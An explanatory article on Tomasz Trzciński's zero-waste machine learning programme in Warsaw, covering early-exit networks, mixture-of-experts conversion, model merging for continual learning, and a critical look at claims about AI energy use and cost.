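# Tomasz Trzciński's zero-waste machine learning and his case for compute efficiency

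## What is zero-waste machine learning, and where did it come from?

Zero-waste machine learning is a research programme to reduce the computing that machine learning models need by reusing computation, information and knowledge they already have. Tomasz Trzciński, a Polish computer scientist, works in computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. He started the programme at IDEAS NCBR, a publicly funded AI research centre in Warsaw, and has led it since 2022. He has also argued publicly for efficiency, citing energy, money and the position of smaller research countries such as Poland.

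### Trzciński's career and the launch of the group

Trzciński earned a double master's degree from universities in Barcelona and Turin in 2010 and a doctorate from EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2014. He worked at Telefónica, Qualcomm and Google during those years, and later held visiting posts at Stanford and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The publications and grants listed in Warsaw University of Technology's *Tomasz Trzciński* suggest that he was interested in efficient computation well before the zero-waste label. In 2012 he and five co-authors published BRIEF, a method that describes a small patch of an image with a short string of bits, so a computer can quickly find the same point in two photographs. Google later funded his work on fast search among such bit strings.

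He also belongs to the ALICE collaboration, which runs one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Zero-Waste Machine Learning* (Trzcinski, Twardowski and colleagues, 2024), the programme's main overview paper, uses ALICE as its opening example. According to the paper, the experiment gathers several petabytes of data every hour, and numerous machine learning models process them.

In 2021, Trzciński and six co-authors presented a method called Zero Time Waste, with "recycling predictions" in its subtitle, at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Trzciński and colleagues later described this line of work as the start of their research on zero-waste methods. On June 21, 2022, IDEAS NCBR (2022) announced that Trzciński would head its third research group, which would work on computer vision. The group's agenda covered the accuracy of models, their speed and the resources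 they consume. In the announcement, Trzciński promised young scientists who joined him work on vision algorithms and "sustainable development of technology, consistent with the zero waste concept", but he did not yet define the concept.

Trzciński now heads the Computer Vision Lab at Warsaw University of Technology, which has made him a full professor. He also directs research and development at the IDEAS Research Institute and runs ELLIS Unit Warsaw, the local branch of a European network of machine learning researchers, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The institute is separate from IDEAS NCBR, which says it became part of AKCES NCBR in December 2025. Trzciński and his team received a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS in 2025, according to a speaker biography, Sektor 3.0's *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*.

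### Some basic concepts

The programme deals almost entirely with neural networks, which are sequences of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and passes the results on. In training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and adjusts the parameters a little each time. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the network runs on new inputs, for instance to identify what a photograph contains. A developer may train a model once or a few times, but every use of it requires computation for inference.

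Researchers often measure the computation that both require in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters and needs roughly two million FLOPs per input, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The count does not depend on the machine, so it is convenient for comparing models. But it leaves out the time and electricity a computer uses to move data, so a fall in FLOPs is only a rough guide to the fall in the electricity bill.

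An ordinary network performs the same amount of arithmetic on a plain picture of a cat as on a picture of a crowded street. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, use the term "conditional computation" for networks in which parts of the calculation switch on or off depending on the input. In one form, the early exit, engineers attach small extra classifiers partway through the network, and the calculation stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. In another, the mixture of experts, a layer consists of separate blocks ("experts"), and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each input. If the million-parameter layer above consisted of eight equal blocks and the router picked two, the calculation would shrink from two million FLOPs to about half a million, plus whatever the router needs.

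Training repeats work in a different way. Suppose a shop has a network that recognises 100 products and wants to add ten more. Retraining from scratch on all 110 repeats most of the earlier work. Training only on the ten new products takes far less compute, but it overwrites parameters the network used to recognise the first 100, and the network stops recognising many of them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the field that tries to train one model on a succession of tasks without starting again and without this forgetting.

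### Three kinds of reuse

Trzciński and colleagues were inspired by the principles of a green, sustainable economy. They want to exploit what is already available rather than limit the computation or memory a model may use. This includes computations from previous processing steps, partial information accessible at run time, and knowledge from previous training sessions. An IDEAS NCBR project description lists the same three as the "pillars" of the research, partly in the same words.

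A family doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis refers the patient to a specialist and sends the test results along, so that the specialist doesn't have to order the same tests again. Early-exit networks can reuse earlier computation in the same way. When the first small classifier is not confident enough to stop, its guess still contains some evidence that a later classifier could use, but common early-exit methods discard it.

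IDEAS NCBR illustrates the use of partial information at run time with photographs taken on a beach. If a system already has information about the location, it can classify the objects in the pictures with much less effort, since parasols and boats are more likely to appear there than snowploughs. This information comes with the input, and the model doesn't have to be retrained to use it.

Knowledge from previous training is the most familiar of the three. A driver who moves from a car to a van has to learn the van's size and handling, but already knows the highway code. Continual learning aims to reuse knowledge in the same way, but a network may lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new.

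The formal definition in the 2024 paper is narrower than this list. Trzciński and colleagues define zero-waste machine learning as a path towards more efficient models that focuses on two aspects of reuse: conditional computation and acquiring knowledge in continually trained models. The paper has no section called information at run time. The closest match is their work on mobile robots, in which a camera takes a few glimpses of a scene and the model uses the glimpses so far to choose where to look next.

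The word "reuse" also fits some of this research better than the rest. An early-exit network that passes its first guesses on to later classifiers is reusing them. Running only two of the eight blocks in a mixture of experts is also a legitimate way to save compute, but the saving comes from skipping the other six blocks rather than from reusing anything.

The zero-waste programme is mainly about recycling computation and parameters, and stored data plays a smaller part than a reader might guess from the name. Three of the continual-learning papers in the overview have "exemplar-free" in their titles, which means that their methods don't store examples from earlier tasks to mix into later training, a simple protection against forgetting. Instead, they rely on more compact traces of the earlier tasks, such as an average description of each class or the previous version of the network. A method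 for adapting models after deployment does keep a small memory buffer.

### Budgets, compression and Green AI

Trzcinski and colleagues set their approach against two existing ones, and cite a single work for each. For fixed computing budgets they cite Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019), in *Budgeted Training*, who asked what performance a given dataset and algorithm can reach within a fixed allowance, which they measured in training steps. Their answer concerns the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that each step makes to the parameters. It should shrink in a straight line and reach zero exactly when the budget runs out. If $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number allowed and $\alpha_0$ the starting rate, then

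$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, a network trained this way for 200 passes through the data classified 95.6% of the validation images correctly. With a quarter of that training it reached 94.1%, and with a tenth it reached 92.2%. With 1%, or two passes, accuracy fell to 66.2%. The method saves compute by planning a short run well, and it reuses nothing from earlier runs.

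The work cited for compression is *GST* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combines two techniques to speed up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The first, pruning, removes parameters that contribute little. *GST* ties the amount of pruning to the reward to keep training stable. The second, block-circulant compression, makes each row in a block of the parameter table a shifted copy of the first, so a block of $n$ rows and $n$ columns needs only $n$ stored numbers instead of $n^2$. Both techniques make the model smaller, whereas a zero-waste method would in principle get more out of the model without changing it.

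In practice, zero-waste machine learning differs from earlier work mainly in emphasis, and the techniques can be combined. The overview describes one of the group's own modules as suitable for a range of "user-defined budgets". Another of the group's methods uses something close to pruning, pushing a network towards sparse activity, where most of its internal signals are zero, before dividing it into experts.

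The relation to "Green AI" is different again. Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni made that proposal in 2020, and a later review, *Green AI* (2025), treats their wording as the anchor for the field: research that "yields novel results while taking into account the computational cost" and that encourages a reduction in resources. Theirs was above all a proposal about what researchers should report and what reviewers should reward. They wanted efficiency to count alongside accuracy, and recommended publishing the number of floating-point operations behind each result. They also split the cost of a result $R$ into three factors,

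$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H,$$

where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training set and $H$ the number of trial runs that researchers make to find good settings.

Zero-waste methods address some of these factors more than others. Conditional computation lowers $E$, mainly at inference. Continual learning and model merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models into one, reduce the amount of old data that a model must process again. Little of the work addresses the number of trial runs, apart from a study of scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training data and so help researchers choose settings in advance. Trzciński and colleagues cite Green AI once, for the point that computation takes time, uses energy and emits carbon, and do not present it as a rival. Their programme can reasonably be seen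 as a set of techniques for an aim that Schwartz and his co-authors had already stated.

The techniques also belong to older fields. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from outside the group, lists Zero Time Waste among "frugal" algorithms, alongside methods that learn from small amounts of data. According to IDEAS NCBR, few researchers had paid attention to recycling inside models. That may be true of the discarded predictions of early-exit networks, but it is hard to reconcile with continual learning, whose purpose has been to reuse earlier knowledge. The new element in 2022 was mostly the decision to treat these problems as one.

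### The four research questions

Trzcinski and colleagues organise the programme around four questions, here in slightly plainer words:

- How can a zero-waste policy and the recycling of computation improve the way models use resources?
- How can researchers train a network's representations (its internal descriptions of the input) efficiently by making the computation conditional?
- How can models accumulate knowledge efficiently, both within continual learning and beyond it?
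- How can researchers evaluate the efficiency of models from the perspective of resource recycling?

They set out to answer all of them. Conditional computation and continual learning each have a long section, and both sections address the general question about recycling. There is no section on evaluation. The summaries of individual methods give the usual measures, such as accuracy and the compute needed for inference, and the conclusion leaves comprehensive evaluation of energy use and carbon footprint to future research.

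The paper gives no measure of waste, so there is no way to show that waste is approaching zero. Without a measure, it is also hard to tell whether a given saving came from reuse or from the older strategies of skipping work and shrinking the model. The abstract also lists a different set of questions, about learning from less data, selecting relevant samples and building on trained models, so the programme's boundaries were apparently still loose two years after its launch.

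### Does the group still use the name?

The label was in regular use throughout the group's time at IDEAS NCBR. In August 2024, when Trzciński received the state title of professor, IDEAS NCBR (2024) introduced him as leader of "Zero-waste machine learning in Computer Vision". ELLIS (2025) still used that name for one focus of his research in February 2025.

Other descriptions from 2025 and 2026 do not use the term "zero-waste". ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *Unit Warsaw*, from about the first half of 2025, lists the corresponding research area as "Efficient and Sustainable Machine Learning Focused on Computer Vision". In *Improving Continual Learning Performance and Efficiency with Auxiliary Classifiers*, Szatkowski et al. (2025) combine early exits with continual learning, which is very close to the 2024 programme, but their abstract calls the result "scalable and efficient". The 2026 version of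 the Warsaw University of Technology profile lists "efficient machine learning" among Trzciński's interests, and ELLIS's *Tomasz Trzciński* profile, as of November 2026, lists "ML & Sustainability".

The name has therefore probably fallen out of use, or is at least used less, but the research continues, with a Polish grant for "dynamic neural networks for efficient machine learning" running until 2027. The evidence for the change is indirect, since profiles are short and there is no announcement of it in any of these texts. The move from IDEAS NCBR to the new institute is a likely explanation, because the name had been the official title of a group at IDEAS NCBR.

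## How do the methods reuse computation and knowledge, and what do they save?

Zero Time Waste and D2DMoE reduce the computation that a trained network performs on each input. MagMax addresses training instead, letting a network learn new tasks without the data from old ones. Trzciński co-authored Zero Time Waste and MagMax, and members of his group wrote D2DMoE without him.

### Zero Time Waste

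Suppose a network has 12 layers of equal cost. Half of the inputs leave at layer 4, 30% leave at layer 8 and the remaining 20% go all the way. The average is

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 12 = 6.8$$

layers, a saving of 43% before the cost of the extra classifiers. But an image that reaches layer 12 has also passed two exits, whose guesses an ordinary early-exit network discards.

Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, use those guesses. They add exits to a trained network without changing its parameters. Each exit receives the scores of the previous one along with the network's internal signals, so it can correct an earlier guess instead of starting afresh. The method then combines the probabilities from all the exits so far. If $p_j^i$ is the probability that exit $j$ gives to class $i$, the combined probability at exit $m$ is

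$$q_m^i = \frac{1}{Z_m}\, b_m^i \prod_{j \le m} \left(p_j^i\right)^{w_m^j}.$$

The exponent $w_m^j$ sets how much exit $j$ counts, $b_m^i$ adjusts for how common a class is, and $Z_m$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training sets $w$ and $b$, which only have to be positive. The calculation stops when the largest $q$ exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a photograph shows either a cat or a dog. The first exit gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and the second gives it 0.72, so neither reaches the threshold alone. With every $w$ and $b$ equal to 1, the product is 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504 for "cat" and 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 for "dog". Dividing 0.504 by the sum of the two products gives 0.857, so the network stops at the second exit. The combined probability can be higher than both individual ones because the weights don't have to add up to one.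 With weights of 0.5 each, it would be only 0.71. Two exits of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent classifiers. Training can lower the weights to account for this.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared their method with Shallow-Deep Networks (SDN), in which each exit works independently, and Patience-Based Early Exit (PBEE), which stops when several exits in a row give the same answer. They tested four network designs on three collections of small images, and one design on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly when the average computation stays within a given share of the original network's.

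| Network and data | Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (original: 68.4) | PBEE | 45.2 | 53.5 | 60.1 | 67.0 |
| | SDN | 47.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| | Zero Time Waste | 51.3 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (original: 76.0) | PBEE | 28.3 | 28.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 |
| | SDN | 33.8 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 75.8 |
| | Zero Time Waste | 34.9 | 54.9 | 70.6 | 76.3 |

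On CIFAR-100, Zero Time Waste matches the original network's accuracy with three quarters of the computation. On ImageNet, the same saving lowers accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. SDN also stops early but recycles nothing, so the gap between SDN and Zero Time Waste is a fair estimate of what recycling contributes. At half the computation, the gap is 4.9 points on CIFAR-100 and only 1.1 on ImageNet. Most of the saving on ImageNet therefore comes from stopping early rather than from recycling.

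Other tests gave larger savings. In the Atari game Q\*bert, a network kept its score with about 45% less computation, and in Pong it used 60% less with a minor loss in score. On medical scans of the retina, Zero Time Waste reached 98.0% accuracy with half the computation of the original network, which reached 94.6%. Wołczyk and colleagues say it can match the original's accuracy with over 75% less computation, but their results show 89.4% accuracy at a quarter of the computation, so the saving must be between 50% and 75%. The original was also a weak baseline, because only its last layer had been trained on retinal scans.

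They also proposed a measure of how much information a network throws away, called Hindsight Improvability. If $C_m$ is the set of examples that exit $m$ classifies correctly and $\overline{C}_m$ the set it gets wrong, then

$$\mathrm{HI}_m = \frac{\left|\overline{C}_m \cap \bigcup_{n<m} C_n\right|}{\left|\overline{C}_m\right|}.$$

If an exit misclassifies 100 images and some earlier exit had 60 of them right, the score is 0.6, and lower is better. Zero Time Waste scored consistently lower than SDN, especially at the later exits. This score is the closest the programme comes to measuring waste, but it applies only to networks with several exits, and no real system could reach zero just by reusing earlier answers, because it has no way to identify which earlier exit was right. One of the published figures looks wrong. Wołczyk and colleagues write that a network with independent exits could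 avoid over 60% of its mistakes, which would raise its accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%, but that rise corresponds to avoiding 40% of them.

Early exits also have a characteristic failure. The first classifiers respond to sharp edges and grey silhouettes, so they misclassify some photographs of birds against a blue sky as aeroplanes, and the calculation ends before the later layers can correct the mistake.

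*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025), a later paper that Trzciński co-authored, casts doubt on leaving the original network unchanged. It compares three ways of training, mostly with SDN-style exits. The first, which Zero Time Waste uses, freezes the trained network and trains only the exits. The second trains the network and exits together from the start. The third, the "mixed" approach proposed in the paper, trains the network first and then trains the network and exits together.

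With a small vision model on ImageNet and a quarter of the computation, the frozen network reached 10% accuracy, while mixed and joint training each reached 36%. With the full computation, the frozen network was slightly ahead of mixed training, at 71.6% against 71.2%. Freezing therefore does badly where early exits should save the most computation, but it requires much less training. In a separate test, training took an average of 523 passes through the data with a frozen network, 1,166 with mixed training and 1,610 with joint training.

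### D2DMoE

The programme's 2024 overview lists D2DMoE and SADMoE separately and gives each a saving of up to 60% of inference compute. They are versions of one work, so the 60% counts only once. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues first described the method in *SADMoE* (2023). A revised version, with the same steps and one change among the four authors, appeared at NeurIPS as *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2024).

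The method converts an ordinary trained network into a mixture of experts in four steps. It relies on activation sparsity, the tendency of most internal signals to be zero or near zero for any given input.

1. **Make the signals sparser.** Szatkowski and colleagues continue training the network with a penalty on the signals $a_i$ in each layer, $(\sum_i |a_i|)^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$. Four equal signals give a penalty of 4, and a single non-zero signal gives 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active units.
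2. **Split each layer into experts.** A clustering algorithm groups units with similar parameters into blocks of equal size.
3. **Train a router.** For each input, a small network learns to predict the norm of each expert's output, meaning its overall size.
4. **Skip the weak experts.** An expert runs only if its predicted norm is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the largest one.

If the router predicts norms of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the cut-off is 2.5 and three experts run. For an easier input with norms of 10, 1, 1 and 0.5, only one runs. An ordinary mixture of experts would run the same number for both inputs. The user can change $\tau$ after deployment without retraining.

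The router also needs a little computation. In BERT, a language model on which they tested the method, each converted layer has 512 experts. By their formula, running the router and a fifth of the experts takes about 23.5% of the original layer's arithmetic, including 3.5 percentage points for the router.

The main baseline was MoEfication, an earlier conversion method that always runs a fixed number of experts. On a task of recognising emotions in text, D2DMoE kept the original accuracy with about half the FLOPs that MoEfication needed. Zero Time Waste did well on this task at the lowest compute budgets but fell behind at medium ones. D2DMoE also beat both methods on ImageNet.

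The saving of up to 60% is the best case, measured in FLOPs at inference. To reach the largest savings, Szatkowski and colleagues also had to convert parts of the attention layers, which relate different parts of the input to each other. They didn't do this for GPT-2, another language model, because it made the predictions worse. They also didn't test the method on extremely large models.

The conversion also needs extra training, which they describe as small. That is true for GPT-2, where the first stage took 1,000 training steps, but the vision model needed 90 passes through ImageNet for that stage alone. By the usual rule of thumb, training on an image takes about three times as much compute as inference, so 90 passes through 1.28 million images take as much compute as running the original model on about 350 million images. Even if the converted model saves 60% per use, it would have to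 process nearly 600 million images to make up for that training. A large online service could process that many, but a hospital or a small company probably wouldn't.

Like any mixture of experts, D2DMoE skips computation rather than reusing it. It does reuse a trained network's parameters, but so does every method that starts from one. "Zero-waste" therefore seems to describe the programme's aim better than the way its methods work. D2DMoE still seems to save more than Zero Time Waste on most compute budgets.

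### MagMax

*MAGMAX* (Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shop's problem of adding ten products to its network without retraining on the first 100. The researchers train a large pre-trained network on one task after another, each time starting from the result of the previous training. After each task, they record how far every parameter has moved from its original value. For each parameter, they take the largest movement so far, in either direction, multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the original value.

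For example, a network might have two parameters, 1.0 and 2.0. Training on the first task changes them to 1.6 and 1.9, or by +0.6 and −0.1. Training on the second task continues from there and ends at 1.4 and 1.2, which differ from the original values by +0.4 and −0.8. The largest change is +0.6 for the first parameter, after the first task, and −0.8 for the second, after the second task. Half of each is added to the original values, so the merged network has the parameters 1.3 and 1.6. Training on a third task would start from 1.4 and 1.2, and the merged network would be used without further training.

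Marczak and colleagues keep the largest change because, in one experiment, the network performed almost as well with only the largest 20% of changes. They also found that training on tasks in sequence reduces a common source of trouble in merging, where one task pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down.

They tested MagMax on four image collections, divided into 5 to 50 tasks. The average accuracy over 14 such tests was as follows.

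| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained network with no further training | 67.2% |
| EWC, an older continual-learning method | 70.8% |
| Averaging of separately trained networks | 71.8% |
| LwF, an older continual-learning method | 72.4% |
| Averaging of sequentially trained networks | 73.1% |
| TIES, an earlier merging method, with sequential training | 74.4% |
| MagMax | 74.5% |
| Training on all the data at once | 87.4% |

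MagMax scored best among the methods that don't use old data, but it achieved only about a third of the improvement that comes from training on everything. Its rule of keeping the largest change barely improves on TIES when both use sequential training, and without sequential training the rule scored just 71.2%. Most of the benefit comes from letting each task build on the previous one, which fits the idea of reusing knowledge fairly well. The rule mattered more on eight other, very different datasets, where MagMax beat the other merging methods by over three points.

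Merging in MagMax needs no training, but each new task requires 10 or 30 passes through its data, depending on the collection, and these update the network's whole image-processing part. The 2024 overview's claim that merging could prepare a model for the next task "without training at all" therefore does not apply to MagMax. The method also has to store the latest network and the record of largest changes, as well as the original.

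Marczak and colleagues don't report how much computation MagMax saves, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose ten tasks of equal size arrive one by one, and a developer retrains on all the data each time, with the same number of passes. If training on one task takes one unit of computation, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, against 10 for MagMax. If the developer can wait until all ten tasks have arrived, a single joint run also takes 10 units and produces a much more accurate network. MagMax therefore makes most sense when a model has to stay up to date, or when the old data is no longer available, for instance for privacy reasons. *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) continues work on the method and deals with "preference-aware" merging for continual learning.

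### AdaGlimpse and partial information

AdaGlimpse, which Trzciński co-authored in 2024, is part of the group's work on robots that choose where to look next. It is designed for cameras that can zoom, so the model learns by reinforcement learning to choose both the position and the scale of each glimpse, whereas earlier methods chose from a fixed grid of glimpses of one size. Trzciński and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods at classifying scenes, dividing them into objects and reconstructing the parts the camera did not see.

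AdaGlimpse both recycles and avoids work, because it reuses earlier glimpses to skip most of the scene. Similarly, a person looking for a light switch in a dark room with a torch checks beside the door and ignores the ceiling. The overview doesn't give a figure for how much computation AdaGlimpse saves.

### Do fewer FLOPs mean less running time?

Reducing computation usually saves time too, but the saving in time tends to be smaller. Zero Time Waste uses the phrase "inference time" throughout its results but defines it as the number of FLOPs, so its percentages don't measure speed. Early exits can be hard to turn into speed on graphics processors, which handle many inputs together. If 255 images in a batch of 256 leave at layer 4 and one goes on to layer 12, the batch may still take nearly the full time, unless the software regroups the inputs.

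The evidence for D2DMoE is better, because Szatkowski and colleagues wrote dedicated software for it and timed the result. On an Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres, the converted vision model took up to 30% less time with no loss of accuracy. They also timed a single layer at three levels of numerical precision, varying the share of experts that ran. These are the times in microseconds.

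| Share of experts that run | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 21 | 19 |
| 50% | 22 | 13 | 12 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Running a tenth of the experts takes 24% of the full time at 32 bits, 33% at 16 bits and 42% at 8 bits. The share rises because the layer needs six or seven microseconds even when no expert runs (bottom row), and this fixed time matters more when lower precision makes everything else faster. So the method can be combined with other ways of saving, but the savings don't simply multiply.

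Converting only some of a model's layers also limits the time saved, however good the software is. If the converted layers account for 60% of the running time, halving their time shortens the whole run by only 30%. The group's Adaptive Computation Modules address part of the problem. They replace a layer with a sequence of small blocks, each refining the previous one's output, and a gate sets how many to run. Because the blocks always run in the same order, there are far fewer combinations than with experts, and Trzciński and colleagues report that running time grows in proportion to FLOPs.

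D2DMoE's first author, Szatkowski, has since become more cautious. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how many of a language model's internal signals can be removed while keeping 99% of its performance. Larger models could generally lose a greater share, which supports the approach. But the share varied a lot between tasks, so a router trained on one dataset may work badly on another. They list D2DMoE among the methods this calls into question, and prefer simpler rules that need no extra training.

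They estimate the practical speed-up from activation sparsity at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times, or 23% to 33% less time. Speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several words and the large model checks them together, can make a language model up to four times faster without changing its output. They therefore recommend activation sparsity as an addition to other techniques, not the main way to make language models faster.

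## Do the environmental and financial arguments hold up?

Trzciński has made his public case for efficiency mostly in short remarks to journalists. In May 2023, IDEAS NCBR (2023) quoted him as saying that developers can improve energy efficiency "already at the stage of building algorithms". He thought this mattered because machine learning models were becoming more common and needed more and more computing power.

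He went further in a July 2024 interview for Science|Business' *Warsaw hub aims for ‘lighthouse role’ in AI energy efficiency*. He compared AI with the American car industry of the 1930s to 1950s, when engines kept getting bigger. AI models likewise have more and more parameters, he said, "but we are not fully aware of the drawbacks". He wanted models to carry efficiency ratings, as washing machines do. He also called efficiency a matter of "business viability" for start-ups.

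Energy was not among the three main threats from AI that Trzciński named in January 2024 at an information day on EU research funding, according to IDEAS NCBR (2024). The first was hype, which could end in disappointment and a lack of money for research. The others were that people might get used to not thinking, and that exaggerated forecasts about jobs might put them off professions such as law or teaching. He may see energy more as an engineering problem than as one of AI's main dangers, though one short talk doesn't show that he considered it unimportant.

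### Two figures in the institute's texts

In the May 2023 text, the institute itself also claims that training a single AI model can emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their entire life cycle. The claim almost certainly comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds for one project and 126,000 pounds for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel. But the project was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs to find a good one. They estimated that training one large network of the kind in question emitted only 192 pounds.

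The estimate for the search was also much too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, explained that the search had used a small substitute task, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training. The estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, which ran the search in efficient data centres. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, but they also had access to the actual records. Their figure of 3.2 tonnes is about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions.

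The five-car figure is nevertheless low for some larger models. Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 552 tonnes, or nearly ten cars' worth. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The networks in the zero-waste papers are far smaller than either model.

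The second figure is from 2022, when IDEAS NCBR wrote that the Internet alone consumes 70 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 70 terawatt-hours (TWh), and cited an infographic from 2020. This is almost certainly too low, which made the institute's argument look weaker than it was. American data centres alone used about 60 TWh a year in the mid-2010s and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient*. The infographic's figure may have originally been an estimate for the United States.

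### How much electricity does AI use now?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their worldwide consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of global electricity demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption by data centres that focus on AI grew by 50%. The agency expected a total of 950 TWh in 2030, and a newer scenario, covered in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), puts it at roughly 1,000 TWh. These totals include work unrelated to AI.

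A single chatbot query uses very little energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that Google's median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in general and 3.91 Wh for queries 15 times the usual length. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. But AI agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per task than simple text generation, according to the IEA.

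Google's figures also show why energy use falls by a smaller percentage than computation. The AI chips account for 58% of the energy per prompt, and the rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines and overheads such as cooling. If a method cut the chips' energy by 60%, the largest saving in FLOPs for D2DMoE, and changed nothing else, the energy per prompt would fall by only about 35%.

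### Does reuse save energy when researchers measure it?

The group's 2024 overview reports savings in computation but gives no figures for energy or carbon. The best measurements of continual learning's energy use come from Trinci, Magistri and colleagues at the University of Florence. In *How green is continual learning, really?* (2024), they tested eight methods, none from Trzciński's group. They started with a vision model with general training and taught it new classes of images in stages. Software recorded the electricity that the graphics processor, main processor and memory used.

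They compared the methods with two simple alternatives. After every stage, joint training retrains the model on all the data so far. Fine-tuning uses only the new data and does nothing to prevent forgetting. The table shows the final accuracy and total training energy for seven of the ten approaches. CIFAR-100 had ten stages of ten classes each, and DN4IL had six stages, each with a different style of image, such as quick drawings or infographics.

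| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: energy (kWh) | DN4IL: accuracy | DN4IL: energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 92.5% | 5.80 | 76.0% | 4.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 1.07 | 30.7% | 1.43 |
| iCaRL | 80.6% | 1.61 | 66.3% | 2.64 |
| CODA-Prompt | 85.7% | 1.48 | 41.0% | 1.96 |
| EASE | 87.1% | 0.79 | 50.7% | 1.05 |
| SimpleCIL | 76.1% | 0.02 | 58.0% | 0.03 |
| RanPAC | 90.7% | 0.12 | 67.9% | 0.20 |

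RanPAC did best overall. It adapts the network only during the first stage, then updates a compact statistical summary of the classes. On CIFAR-100 it used 98% less energy than joint training and lost less than two points of accuracy, but on DN4IL it lost eight points. So reusing knowledge can save a lot of energy, but it loses more accuracy when the new images look very different from the old ones.

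The energy saving also depends on what continual learning is compared with. Joint training used 5.4 times as much energy as fine-tuning, close to the ratio of 55 to 10 in the MagMax estimate. A developer who waited and trained once on all the data would therefore need only about 1.1 kWh, less than iCaRL or CODA-Prompt used, and would get a more accurate network. RanPAC would still use almost 90% less energy than that single training run.

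MagMax trains much more of the network at every stage than RanPAC does, so its training energy would probably be closer to that of fine-tuning. Its advantage is at inference, where the merged network is no larger than the original and processes each image once. CODA-Prompt and similar methods need two passes per image, which roughly doubles the energy. EASE needs an extra pass for every stage it has learned. Trinci and colleagues calculated that the extra inference energy would cancel RanPAC's training savings after more than ten million predictions, and EASE's after far fewer.

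Trzciński's group also planned to show savings outside the laboratory. The public summary of his grant from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), *Dynamic Neural Networks for Efficient Machine Learning*, describes plans to test the methods at CERN's ALICE experiment and integrate them into the computing system there, but contains no results. IDEAS NCBR also offered small firms advice and training on zero-waste techniques through Mazovia EDIH, an EU-funded project that ran from 2023 to 2025. IDEAS NCBR's description of the service lists lower costs and a smaller environmental impact among the benefits, but gives no figures and names no firm that achieved them.

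### What would a start-up save?

Computing is a real expense for a small firm, but electricity is only a small part of it. Strubell and colleagues examined the records of a six-month project that took 4,789 training runs to develop one language-processing model. They estimated that the electricity cost $9,870 and that renting the same computing power in the cloud would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. The electricity cost was therefore 3% to 10% of the rental price.

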